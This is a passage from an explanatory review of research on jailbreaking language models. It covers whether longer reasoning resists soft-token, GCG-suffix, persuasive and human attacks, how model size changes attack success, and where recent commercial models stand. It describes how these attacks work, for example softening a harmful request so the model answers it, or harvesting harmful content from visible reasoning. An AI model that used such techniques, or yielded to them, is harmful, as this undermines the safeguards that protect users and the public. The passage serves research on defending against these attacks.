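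### More reasoning for language models

A language model can use more computation on an answer by writing out more reasoning first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this protects two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models on the attacks. Adversarial training requires a defender to guess which alterations an attacker will use, but longer reasoning might help against attacks nobody has anticipated.

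Many of the experiments used arithmetic tasks, which leave no doubt about what the model should do. The prompt contained a problem and a marked passage that the attacker controlled and the model was supposed to ignore. The attack succeeded if the model output a chosen wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one.

The attack most like a nonsensical suffix used "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of real tokens. The attacker optimises them using the model's weights. This is more powerful than GCG, which has to choose tokens from the vocabulary, but ordinary users could not do it. More reasoning reduced the attack's success on nearly all the arithmetic tasks, including on problems the attacker had not used to optimise the soft tokens. With enough soft tokens, though, the attack still worked well at the longest reasoning the researchers tested.

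More reasoning also helped on the arithmetic tasks against readable attacks, which another language model wrote and revised after each failure. The same attacking model did much better with harmful requests. It usually succeeded within a few of the 25 attempts it was allowed, and more reasoning made little difference.

Zaremba and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of reasoning. Early on, the attacker usually removed the harmful intent from the request and asked for general information on the same subject. Answering the new request may not break any rule, but the automated judge compared the answer with the original request. As with some of Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts, the attack may have worked by asking for something milder.

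The contrast therefore reflects how clear the rules are as much as whether the attack is nonsense or an argument. Reasoning helps against both kinds of attack when a task has only one correct answer. When the rules allow some answers on a dangerous subject, an attacker can look for a version of the request that seems acceptable, and a model that reasons carefully may still accept it. The researchers did not test GCG suffixes on harmful requests, so their results don't show whether reasoning protects against nonsense in this setting too.

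In another experiment, 40 people tried to get harmful answers from the model without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little change across the three levels in between. Prompts that had worked at another level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The attackers could use any tactic, so these figures don't measure the effect of persuasion alone, but they show that more reasoning gave some protection against human attackers.

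Later studies found limits to the benefit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning improved or maintained the robustness of open models when only the final answer counted. When attackers could also see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model may write something harmful in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer, and the longer it reasons, the more chances it has to write something harmful.

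McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps most when a model's training has prepared it for the kind of input used in the attack. They tested this on models that read images as well as text. One such model gained little from more reasoning until the researchers trained its image-processing part to resist altered images, and then it gained significantly. KataGo fits the same pattern, since it gained more from search after retraining. If the idea holds for jailbreaks, more reasoning may not help a model refuse when it has never learned to handle suffixes or persuasion.

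### Larger models

GCG seems to work less well on larger models. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether attacks succeeded, and found that the success rate fell from 62.6% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that a larger model makes the search harder because the loss varies in a more complicated way as tokens change.

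The researchers tested only three models, each from a different developer, so the effect of size can't be separated from differences in safety training or from the fact that GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. They also kept the search short to save computation, and a longer search might have succeeded more often on the largest model. The type of request mattered too. For harmful coding tasks, GCG succeeded 12.3% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 63.4% on the Llama model.

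Chua and colleagues' results allow a better comparison for persuasion, because they tested a small and a large model from each of two families. The score for persuasive prompts rose from 0.655 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.788 on the 70B model, but fell from 0.728 on Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.647 on the 72B model. Qwen's average across all four attacks also fell, from 0.632 to 0.523, although Chua and colleagues write that larger models are more compliant under attack because such models understand adversarial prompts better.

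Zeng and colleagues found persuasion very slightly more effective against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5. As in the Llama result, the larger model did worse, but in both comparisons it may have received higher ratings because its answers were more detailed. GCG appears to become less effective as models get larger. Persuasion may not, but there is no consistent evidence that it becomes more effective.

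### Where current models stand

The most recent commercial models resist both kinds of jailbreak much better than the models of 2023, though the evidence for suffixes is thinner. Hofer and colleagues' strings almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they were prompt injections carried over from another model. Franco's persuasive prompts, each written by another model for the specific request, succeeded somewhat more often on two of three recent Claude models.

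These tests don't show that current models resist nonsense better than persuasion. A fair test would give both attackers the same model and requests and a similar budget. Attackers can write a persuasive prompt for any model they can talk to, but GCG needs the victim's weights or at least its output probabilities, which companies can withhold. Some of the apparent resistance to suffixes may therefore come from limited access rather than from a change in the model.

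Access is less of an obstacle in Go, because KataGo is open-source and anyone can train against the latest version. Franco's adaptive attacker, which had only the models' replies, succeeded far less often than the newest cyclic adversary did against KataGo, but the Go adversary could train against a copy of its victim.
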